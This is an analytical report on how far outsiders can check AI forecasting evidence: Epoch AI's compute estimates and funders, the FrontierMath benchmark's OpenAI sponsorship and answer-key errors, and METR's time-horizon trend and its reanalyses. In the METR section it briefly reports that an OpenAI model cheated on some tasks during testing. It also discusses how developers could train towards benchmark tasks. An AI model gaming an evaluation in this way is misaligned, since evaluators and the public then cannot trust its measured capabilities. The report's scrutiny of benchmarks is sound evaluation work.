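In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, describes projects for the British research agency ARIA and the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio. Each client received a short private report with Epoch's analysis, while Epoch released the data publicly. This is much better for outsiders than keeping everything private, but they cannot check whether the data support what Epoch told the clients.

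When Epoch AI considers a partner, it asks whether it will have "full editorial independence over publishable outputs". This question wasn't on the list Sevilla published in June 2025, so Epoch appears to have added it later. The rule is sensible, but readers have to trust that the contracts follow it, and it doesn't cover work that stays private.

Epoch also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, within a diversified portfolio. It reasons that gains would increase its capacity in the scenarios where its work matters most. The investments give Epoch a financial interest, of unstated size, in the success of the industry it measures.

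Having many kinds of funder does not guarantee that their biases cancel out, because philanthropists, AI companies and investors could all welcome evidence that AI is growing very quickly. An estimate is therefore not necessarily neutral just because funders with different aims accept it. Nothing here shows that Epoch has slanted its work to suit its funders.

### Testing a forecast for 2030

Google DeepMind also worked with Epoch on a joint report in 2024/25. An AI company might pay for a prediction of the largest training run in mid-2030, and this example shows how far open data can help before anyone can score a long-range forecast.

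The obvious approach is to extend the trend from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Over five years, multiplying by 5 each year gives about 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, multiplying by 4 gives 5 × 10²⁹, and multiplying by 6 gives 4 × 10³⁰. The choice of growth rate alone changes the result almost eightfold, and any reader can check the arithmetic.

Open data can also show that extending the trend is probably a mistake. The largest data centre that Epoch AI knows of, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, the data centre could do about 2.4 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days. Reaching the central forecast for 2030 would take roughly 650 such data centres running for the same 100 days. With today's chips, they would draw about 700 gigawatts, more than the United States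 uses on average.

Better chips and longer training runs would reduce that number, but a forecaster still has to estimate how much chips will improve, how much money investors will provide and how quickly companies can build power plants. Past trends can inform these estimates but don't settle them. Two honest forecasters could easily disagree by a factor of ten, which leaves plenty of room for a funder's preference to influence the forecast.

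Inferring a model's abilities from its training compute requires even more judgement. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures showing how loosely the two can be connected. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three versions of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. Kaplan used the comparison to illustrate what reinforcement learning can add. The scores are not perfectly comparable, because Anthropic did not run all the tests in the same way.

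| Step in the forecast | Can a reader check it with open data? |
|---|---|
| Compute of today's largest training run | Yes, but the answer may be off by a factor of several |
| Past growth rate | Yes, including with different models or start dates |
| Whether growth continues to 2030 | Partly: current chips, power and spending are public, but future ones are a judgement |
| What the resulting AI will be able to do | Mostly not: past test scores are public, but their link to compute and to useful work is a judgement |

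An AI company that wanted a particular answer would therefore do best to influence the last two steps. Publishing the spreadsheet would not reveal that influence, but it would let critics rerun the calculations with their own assumptions.

### Numbers only the company can check

Kaplan's post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), also raised questions about the compute estimates that such forecasts start from. Radar Digital reported that he said in the post that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to a later clarification on Twitter, relayed in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), this figure includes reinforcement learning and other late stages of training.

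Vladimir Nesov, an outside estimator, responded within a day. In a comment on that post, Nesov had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After Kaplan's statement, Nesov guessed that Anthropic had used the equivalent of 25,000 H100s rather than 50,000, and a number format in which each chip does half as many operations per second. These changes reduce the estimate to about 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To keep the estimate consistent with Anthropic's likely profit margins, Nesov also had to assume a smaller model and less efficient use of the chips. Nesov changed all these assumptions to fit one sentence from the company, and outsiders can't confirm any of them.

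The statement is also hard to turn into data, because "most" does not identify which models fell below the limit. Nesov thinks Anthropic's largest models probably exceeded it. The statement does not overturn Epoch's growth rate, which depends on the largest training runs across the industry. But if outsiders have overestimated other companies' recent models in the same way, the true growth rate is lower than the published one.

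Anthropic may well be right, because it has the records and outsiders were guessing. But it has reasons to prefer a low number, which makes its researchers look efficient and would keep its models below any legal threshold set at 10²⁶ FLOP. Kaplan was also arguing that training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do, and surprisingly low figures support that argument.

Epoch's confidence labels don't capture this problem. Under Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a figure that the developer reports directly counts as "Confident" because there is little room for error in estimating it. That is reasonable as a measure of estimation error, but it assumes the developer is honest, so a careful outside estimate can get a worse label than an unverified company claim.

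Anthropic's total spending is easier to see, but it can't show which figure is right. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026) that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 70 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation. At $2 an hour, that is about $140 million, or 1.4% of the quarter's spending. A run ten times as large would still fit comfortably in the budget.

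An independent auditor could settle the question by examining the company's records. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute between AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. Kaplan's own proposal would give independent evaluators access to laboratories' internal processes. To check the claim about Claude, auditors would need more detail than the broad categories in Lifland's example, because they would have to match individual training runs to the models Anthropic released.

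## FrontierMath, a benchmark commissioned by a company it tests

Epoch AI lets anyone download its compute estimates, but it keeps nearly all of FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark, secret. FrontierMath has several hundred problems that usually take a specialist hours or days. Each has a definite answer, such as a large whole number or a matrix, which a program can check. OpenAI commissioned most of the problems and owns them. AI companies quote their models' scores on FrontierMath, and some forecasting questions are resolved using those scores.

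### Why the problems are secret

Language models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet. If a benchmark's problems and answers end up in that text, which researchers call *contamination*, a model can get a high score by remembering them. Suppose a model could solve 10% of a benchmark's problems unaided, but has memorised the answers to 20% of all the problems. It would score about 28%, and readers couldn't tell from the score alone how much of it came from memorisation.

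Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced the benchmark in *FrontierMath*. They required every problem to be new and unpublished, and released only five samples. Epoch AI also blocks bots from its logs of models' answers to keep the logs out of training data. For FrontierMath, it makes only the logs for sample problems public.

This secrecy rules out most of the benefits of open data. Outsiders can read Epoch's testing code, its instructions to the models and, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 12 of the 338 problems in the current version. They can't rerun the full test, check the other 326 problems for mistakes or judge their difficulty. They have to trust the people who hold the problems, so it matters who those people are and who pays them.

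### How OpenAI's role became public

More than 60 mathematicians helped create FrontierMath. The November 2024 announcement reported that none of six leading models could solve more than 2% of it. The paper describing the benchmark did not mention OpenAI at that point.

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI unveiled its o3 model and reported that it had solved 25.2% of the FrontierMath problems. The same day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch added a sentence to the paper thanking OpenAI for its support. In January 2025, an Epoch contractor complained on the online forum LessWrong that most contributors had believed only Epoch would use their problems.

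*‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) reports that Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus demanded that OpenAI disclose whether it had trained on the problems, directly or indirectly. In the discussion of *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, one of the contributing mathematicians recalled guessing from the start that the project had an industry sponsor, probably OpenAI, and drafting an email to withdraw but never sending it.

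Epoch gave two accounts of what it was allowed to tell the mathematicians. Besiroglu first said that the contract prevented Epoch from disclosing who was paying and how much of the data OpenAI could see. Later that month, Epoch AI wrote in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement publicly, but had always been free to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. The accounts are compatible if the contract protected only OpenAI's identity and its access to the data, but then the contract doesn't explain why many contributors didn't know that any AI company was involved. Epoch conceded that it should have told them more systematically.

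Epoch had asked for permission to name OpenAI before the November announcement, but received it only shortly before the o3 launch. For six weeks, FrontierMath therefore appeared to have no ties to any company whose models it tested. This probably made o3's score seem more impressive than it would have if people had known that OpenAI owned the test.

### What OpenAI can see

OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems that form the core of FrontierMath and later paid for harder ones. It has all 300 original problems and the solutions to 250 of them. Epoch may test any company's models on the full set and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. These terms give OpenAI an advantage over its competitors and a veto over outside review.

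OpenAI also promised verbally not to train its models on the problems. Outsiders can't verify this, and the promise doesn't rule out subtler uses. For example, a company could try ten training methods and keep whichever scored best on FrontierMath, without training on any of its problems. Nat McAleese of OpenAI wrote on Twitter that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 at all. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it without an independent test.

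That test was supposed to use a *holdout set* of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI doesn't have. Epoch chose them at random, so they should be about as difficult as the other 250. If a model has memorised solutions to those 250, it should do noticeably worse on the holdout set.

The holdout set, intended as a safeguard, was not ready when OpenAI announced o3's score or when Epoch first cited it to reassure people. In his apology, Besiroglu described it as already allowing Epoch to verify models' abilities. But Glazer described it at around the same time as a set "we are developing", and Epoch later confirmed that it was unfinished.

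Even a finished holdout set of 50 problems can detect only fairly serious contamination. Suppose a model solves 60 of the 250 problems (24%) but only 7 of the 50 (14%). A model that had never seen a solution would, by chance, do at least this much worse on the holdout set between 5% and 10% of the time. A company could also hire mathematicians to solve the 50 problems, since it has the questions. The comparison also wouldn't reveal whether a company had tuned its training methods to this style of problem, because that would raise scores on both sets.

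### OpenAI's scores and Epoch's

Epoch's own tests of OpenAI's models produced much lower scores than OpenAI had reported.

| Model | OpenAI's reported score | Epoch's score |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, set to reason at length | 32% | 11% |
| o3 | 25% | about 10% |

The o3-mini figures appear in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a LessWrong post from March 2025. Epoch published its result for o3 on 18 April 2025, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*.

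There are several innocent explanations for the gap. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reports that the o3 OpenAI tested in December had more computing power than the version it released in April. OpenAI may also have used better *scaffolding*, the software that lets a model use tools and check its work, or more *test-time compute*, the computing power a model uses while answering. OpenAI and Epoch may have used different subsets of the problems. OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure for o3 that matched Epoch's, although the higher one got the attention.

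Glazer had access to the reasoning behind o3-mini's high score. In a comment on the LessWrong post, he described it as extremely long and said the model often caught its own errors and tried again. This suggests that much of the score came from extra computing power, since a model that had memorised the answers would have little need to search for them. But few people outside Epoch and OpenAI can compare that reasoning with the problems.

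Epoch's tests show that people using the released models should have expected less than half the advertised performance, at least in Epoch's setup, but they don't show that OpenAI invented its scores. The tests also count in Epoch's favour, because it published results that embarrassed a company that had paid it. The holdout set had produced no visible results by then. The LessWrong post describes a search in March 2025 that found no scores on it.

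*AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a stricter procedure that Epoch later used to test a Google DeepMind system. Epoch's staff entered the problems and collected the answers themselves. Google DeepMind was a client for the evaluation, according to Epoch AI's list of funders, but its developers could not see the problems or watch the system work. The system solved 23 of 48 problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. This score isn't directly comparable with those of other models, because Epoch normally limits how much text a model can process per problem and this system had no such limit.

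### Errors in 42% of the problems

Blind testing helps little if the benchmark's answers are wrong. In a notice dated 11 May 2026 on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI disclosed that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid. Epoch released version 2 on 12 June, after a human review.

| | Problems in version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
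|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

Earlier estimates of the error rate were far lower. In 2024, expert mathematicians reviewed every problem, and second reviews of a random sample found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. Value The Markets' *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors* gives a previous estimate of 7% to 10%.

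Bad luck in sampling is a very unlikely explanation. If 42% of problems were faulty and the second reviewers had checked just 30 problems perfectly, the chance of finding two or fewer errors would have been about 1 in 50,000. Unless the problems added later were much worse, the reviewers must have missed most of the errors in their sample. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a general weakness of human checking, because experts who write difficult tasks often leave assumptions unstated. They built an AI system that looks for such faults one task at a time.

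Scores rose across the board in version 2, while the ranking of models stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. If version 1 had marked correct solutions wrong on every faulty problem, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 58%. A forecaster who saw scores level off near 58% could have mistaken errors in the answer key for a limit on AI's mathematical ability.

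These errors are poor evidence of funder bias. They made AI models look worse, which OpenAI had no obvious reason to want, and correcting them left a competitor's model in the lead.

Wrong answers in the key can help detect contamination. A model that has memorised the key will tend to repeat its errors, so correcting them should lower that model's score and raise the score of a model that works out its answers. If OpenAI's models had relied heavily on memorised solutions, they should have fallen behind their competitors in version 2. The rankings stayed stable, which is mildly reassuring, but rankings are a crude measure, and many corrections may have changed a problem's wording rather than its answer. Epoch could run a much more precise test by checking which models gave the key's wrong answers in version 1.

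OpenAI also appears in Epoch's list of funders as the client for a "FrontierMath Data Audit" in 2026. This is probably the audit that led to version 2, but Epoch doesn't list its price or scope, and didn't mention the payment when it announced version 2 in its newsletter. It is unclear from the list whether OpenAI helped decide which problems to correct or remove, or whether it received the new solutions. It is reasonable for the owner of a faulty benchmark to pay to repair it, but Epoch had promised in January 2025 to be open about sponsorship and data access from the outset, and a short description of this contract would have helped it keep that promise.

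### Would publishing the problems have helped?

The sample problems give a small indication of how quickly outsiders might have found the errors. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* describes a formula that made no sense in one of the original five. The paper's author spotted the error in about five minutes and reported it, but by then the problem had been public for four months. The mathematician who wrote the problem corrected the formula but replied that models seemed to have understood the intended meaning. Apparently few people had read even the samples closely, so publishing hundreds more problems in 2024 might not have exposed many errors at first.

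If outsiders had had the problems, by 2026 they would probably have found the errors faster than Epoch did. AI models had become good enough to help with the checking, and outsiders could have looked for problems where several rival models gave the same answer but the official one was different. Sous (2026), in *Is Physics Dead?*, describes a similar outside audit in physics, in which Yale physicists re-graded models' answers on leading benchmarks. They found broken evaluations, and concluded that the best models were close to the maximum score on tests the models had seemed to be failing. *Every benchmark is broken* recommends letting anyone report faults in a benchmark, as programmers do with open-source software, but acknowledges that this is hard to do while keeping the benchmark secret.

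Secrecy also made FrontierMath scores hard to interpret. After o3 scored 25%, Glazer expected it to do extremely well at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. But the LessWrong post's author, a former Olympiad medallist, couldn't get o3-mini to solve any recent Olympiad problem, although it had scored even higher on FrontierMath. The author suspected that many FrontierMath problems test calculation and familiarity with standard methods more than the creativity that proofs require. Readers could have judged this for themselves if they had been able to see the problems.

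Publishing the problems would have let them into the training data of later models, making those models' scores unreliable. Epoch would then have had to commission new problems from experts. The best models scored below 2% in 2024, so publishing then would have wasted a test that could have been useful for years. Keeping the problems secret was reasonable at the time, but it would have been better to also show them to more independent reviewers under confidentiality agreements.

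Glazer later doubted that so much secrecy was worthwhile. He suggested collecting about 30 new problems at a time, testing all the models immediately and then publishing the problems. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, now works similarly. In October 2026 it gave five AI systems 24 hours to solve ten problems, and 30 experts then graded the anonymised solutions. The best system solved nine. Nine days after testing ended, First Proof published the problems, the human and AI solutions, the referees' reports and the system logs. Critics can check all of this without affecting the results, because the models have already answered. But each problem changes the score by 10 percentage points, and a new batch may be easier or harder than the last, so it is difficult to measure a trend, which is what forecasters need most.

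Epoch has also tried using problems that nobody has solved, so there is no answer to leak. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. A reader who distrusts Epoch can run the checker on a claimed proof, but must still confirm that the Lean version of the problem matches the original. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* reports that Epoch had AI translate 18 of the problems into Lean, and warns that some of the translations may contain errors. The test also becomes less useful for measuring progress each time a solution is published, because later models can learn from it.

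The best scores on the original FrontierMath are now close to 90%, so the benchmark has little left to measure, and publishing its problems would do much less harm than in 2024. Publication would let outsiders check the corrections and look for signs of contamination in old results. In October 2026, Epoch launched an initiative to audit AI benchmarks (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). An independent auditor of FrontierMath would still need OpenAI's written permission to see most of the problems.

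## METR's time-horizon data and its reanalysis

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, publishes far more of the evidence behind its best-known result, a chart of *time horizons*, than Epoch AI does for FrontierMath. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. METR has found that the horizons of leading models double every few months.

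People with very different interests rely on METR's time-horizon chart, so it matters whether outsiders can check the slope of its line. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) presume that the chart has convinced many people of AI's future investment returns, and report that it also helped build support for slowing AI down.

### From timed tasks to a trend line

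METR uses self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score. It pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and times them. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average but don't know the project, much like a new employee. When METR has no reliable timings for a task, it uses an estimate, as it did for 29% of the tasks that Nguyen and Fithian examined.

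Each AI model then attempts each task several times, typically six or eight. METR fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, close to METR's fit for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model has a 50% chance of success on a 12-hour task, about 70% on a three-hour task and about 40% on a 24-hour task. Its chance reaches 80% only on tasks of about 70 minutes or less. The model usually works much faster than a human, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that it can work alone for 12 hours.

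Finally, METR plots the leading models' horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
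| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a work week | not comparable: newer tasks |

The first four estimates come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026. The figures for Opus 4.6 appear in Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and those for Mythos Preview in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from a November 2026 METR update, as reported in Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

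METR's first estimate, in March 2025, put the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months. More recent models have improved faster. In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, or about 4.3 months, largely because the tasks had changed. The November update puts it at about 3.6 months, according to Faisal.

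### Four months or seven

A forecast of when AI will reach a one-month horizon depends heavily on the doubling time. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5.3 hours, so the horizon would have to grow by a factor of about 31, or roughly five doublings.

| Doubling time | Time for five doublings | Date of a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|
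| 4 months | 20 months | July 2027 |
| 7 months | 35 months | October 2028 |

An error in the starting point matters less. If the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was half METR's estimate, each date would be one doubling time later, which is four or seven months.

The following year provided a rough test of the two doubling times. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would be about 43 hours in November 2026, compared with about 17 hours if it doubled every seven. The reported horizon of a work week is much closer to the first figure, although METR had changed the tasks again. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra publicly forecast that the longest horizon at year's end would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40. By March, when she was working at METR, she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative.

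### What outsiders can recompute

METR publishes its analysis code and the results of the models' attempts, so anyone can refit the curves and the trend line. It has published only 34 of the 228 tasks, and keeps the rest private for the same reason that Epoch keeps most FrontierMath problems private.

Outsiders can therefore find a mistake in the statistics, but will struggle to find one in a task. In the January 2026 revision, METR removed 15 tasks and changed 53. Some of these tasks had confusing instructions or faulty scoring, or made it easy for a model to get credit without doing the work. Someone with only the table of results could not have identified most of these faults.

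METR also chooses which models to test. It warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record, and in May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without an estimate. METR says it publishes every estimate it is confident in once the model is public. That is a good rule against selective publication, but readers have to trust METR to decide which estimates are good enough.

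### Four curves that fit the same past

The most useful outside check of the trend came in early 2026, when Moss reanalysed the public data in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, using a method from educational testing. The method estimates students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions together, so students who face harder questions don't look weaker than they are. Moss treated the AI models as students and the tasks as questions, and allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty.

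Assuming exponential growth, Moss found a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1. This matches METR's figure and confirms the calculation behind it, but it is not an independent measurement because Moss used the same tasks, attempts and human times.

Moss also tried three other growth curves. All four fitted the data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The longer of the two horizons Moss projected, 125 years, is a threshold from the AI Futures Project's timelines model.

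| Shape of growth | Mean date for a one-month horizon | Mean date for a 125-year horizon | 95% interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Accelerating (quadratic) | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Flexible (power law) | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never | |

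The one-month dates are later than July 2027 partly because Moss apparently counts all of the roughly 730 hours in a month, not just the 167 working hours.

Thomas Kwa, a main author on METR's original study, replied that METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that some of these curves would probably fit the earlier years badly. Moss added the older models and again found almost no difference in fit. Anyone with the data can repeat this comparison, which is a success for openness.

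A small calculation shows why the same data leave the forecast so uncertain. The data since GPT-4 cover about 33 months. Take a straight trend line on the logarithmic scale and bend it slightly, so that t months after GPT-4's release it differs from the original by

0.00275 × [(t − 16.5)² − 90.75] doublings.

During the 33 months, the two lines never differ by more than a factor of 1.4. METR's error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, so it is hard to tell from the measurements which line is right. One year after the data end, the lines differ by a factor of four, and after four years by a factor of more than 2,000.

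More data from the same 33 months would help only if they made the error bars much smaller, so forecasters have to choose a curve using arguments from outside the data. In a METR note on the limits of the method, Kwa describes the argument that growth must eventually become faster than exponential, because an AI that could do everything humans can would have an unlimited time horizon. But forecasters can't infer from this when the acceleration will start or how strong it will be. Shortages of money or electrical power could also slow the growth of training compute, which might slow the growth of horizons.

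A funder could get an early date by hiring a forecaster who believes in the accelerating curve, but a critic could rerun the forecast with the exponential curve and find that this choice alone moved the date for a 125-year time horizon by two and a half years. Data from new models will gradually narrow the choice between the curves, provided METR can still measure those models accurately.

### The dispute over 80% horizons

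A model that fails half the time is of limited use, so METR also reports 80% horizons. Moss argued that these were about ten times too long. The dispute was about what "80%" means when some tasks are much harder than others of the same length. Suppose a model succeeds 99% of the time on an easy one-hour task, 80% on an average one and 20% on a hard one. Its success rate is 80% on the typical task but 66% on one of the three picked at random.

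Moss thought that users care about how a model does on a random task, while METR's numbers were for a typical one. METR had originally reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Moss calculated about 21 minutes for typical tasks and less than one minute for random ones.

Kwa answered that METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task, including the hard ones, and never calculates the difficulty of a typical task, so its figures should be closer to Moss's figures for random tasks. For the latest model in Moss's first analysis, METR's figure was 42 minutes, while Moss's were 110 minutes for typical tasks and 5 minutes for random ones. Moss conceded that METR's figures don't describe typical tasks, but doubted that they describe random ones either.

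Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, said in the discussion that he had built a similar model and agreed with Moss that the random task was the right one to use. But his 80% horizons for recent models were about twice as long as METR's, while Moss's were about a tenth as long as METR's.

Barry suspected that the estimated human times explained the difference. If METR records a task as taking one hour but it really takes five, AI models will fail it more often than other one-hour tasks. Moss's analysis treated the recorded times as exact, so it would count such errors as variation in difficulty and shorten the 80% horizon. Barry had handled the estimated times separately.

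An outsider can partly check this, because the public files mark which times are estimates. But the data Moss used gave only one average time per task, and measuring the error in those averages requires the individual times. Moss expected that, without them, the answer would depend mostly on the analyst's prior assumptions. METR's staff had the individual times, and Barry later reported in a METR note that 80% of single human attempts fell within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within about a factor of 4. Outsiders needed both figures to settle the argument but could not check them.

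*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-examined the human times in November. Allowing for errors in those times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but accounting for humans' failed attempts made the horizons 28–47% longer. If stronger professionals had attempted the harder tasks, those tasks would look too short, which could bias the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data.

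### How the newest horizons depend on modelling choices

METR's staff have publicly reported several problems with their own numbers. Barry explains in a METR note that a mistake had made the fitted curves too flat. METR corrected it in March 2026, which shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The mistake had made the newest models look better than they were, which a funder hoping for fast progress might like, but METR announced the correction itself.

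The remaining problems are harder to fix. AI models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which flattens the logistic curve and makes it cross 50% at a longer task length. Barry showed this by changing every failure of Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. This would make it a better model, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Fitting other reasonable curves shortened recent models' horizons by up to 35%, and a rough correction for errors in the human times shortened the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25–40%. Most of these results stay within METR's wide confidence intervals. Barry considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of the statistics.

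Equal steps on the chart may not represent equal progress either. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their estimates predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's method did. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they see no reason to assume that longer tasks will follow the same pattern.

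Kwa also thinks many readers take the individual estimates too literally, and he regards the long-run slope as the main result. Before METR changed its tasks, it gave Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, and Kwa wrote in his METR note that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. METR's follow-up work found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen.

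### Training towards the tasks

Openness about the tasks also makes it easier to inflate a model's measured horizon. The leading models of 2025 mostly had horizons between one and four hours, and *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that only 14 of METR's tasks, whose topics were public, fell in that range. A developer could, even by accident, train a model on similar problems and lengthen its horizon without making it much better at other work. The post speculated that Anthropic's models did badly on some of these tasks because Anthropic avoids training them in cybersecurity.

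This gives AI companies a way to influence the chart without paying METR. A long horizon is good publicity, and a company can try to get one through its choice of training material.

The main reply is that the long-run trend doesn't rest on those 14 tasks. It goes back to 2019 and uses tasks that take humans from seconds to many hours. If horizons appeared to double ten times in 70 months, the doubling time would be seven months. If gaming had doubled the last measurement, there would really be nine doublings, and the true doubling time would be only slightly longer, at 7.8 months. Over a single year with three apparent doublings, however, the same gaming would make a true doubling time of six months look like four. The reply is therefore much stronger for the seven-month trend than for the recent acceleration, which has more influence on forecasts of the next few years.

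In a related check, Barry's METR note compares each model's horizon on all tasks with its horizon on the private ones. For most models the two differed by no more than 10%, but counting only private tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from a few public tasks that involve optimising machine learning code. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry's simple tests found no sign that the model had memorised them. He suspected that the model is good at optimisation and that the drop shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate. The check would not reveal whether a company had trained on the topics the tasks cover, because that would help with private tasks too.

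Models can also cheat during the test, as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did on some tasks when METR tested it in June 2026. Metavert reports a horizon of about 11 hours if METR counts those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it leaves them out and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR considered none of these numbers reliable. Published results let readers see how much the scoring rule changes the horizon, but METR still has to decide which attempts were cheating.

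### Longer tasks with fewer timings

As models improve, the chart depends more on tasks that no human has completed under timed conditions. In the January 2026 collection, METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. Kwa's note cites a colleague's warning that consistent errors in the estimates for long tasks could distort how much progress appears to have accelerated in 2025. Publishing the code doesn't correct such errors, because everyone who runs it uses the same estimates.

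METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal says most of the human times in the new collection are also estimates. Real work may also be harder than METR's tidy tasks. Faisal cites a calculation by the investor Ramez Naam, who used data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published about their own employees' tasks. Naam estimated 80% horizons on this work of about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. Extrapolating METR's chart gave figures 33 and 41 times higher, respectively.

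Some of the new tasks require judgement, so a program can't score them. In one, models designed new tests of AI. METR's researchers graded the designs and found none useful, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Tasks like this are closer to real research but harder for outsiders to check, because another group of researchers could reasonably grade the same designs differently.

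## The AI 2027 timelines model and its critics

METR's chart shows the length of tasks that AI models have managed so far. The AI Futures Project, a small US nonprofit, has made the best-known attempt to use that trend to forecast when much more powerful AI will arrive. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work on scenario planning at OpenAI. Eli Lifland, who co-leads its research, ranks second on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

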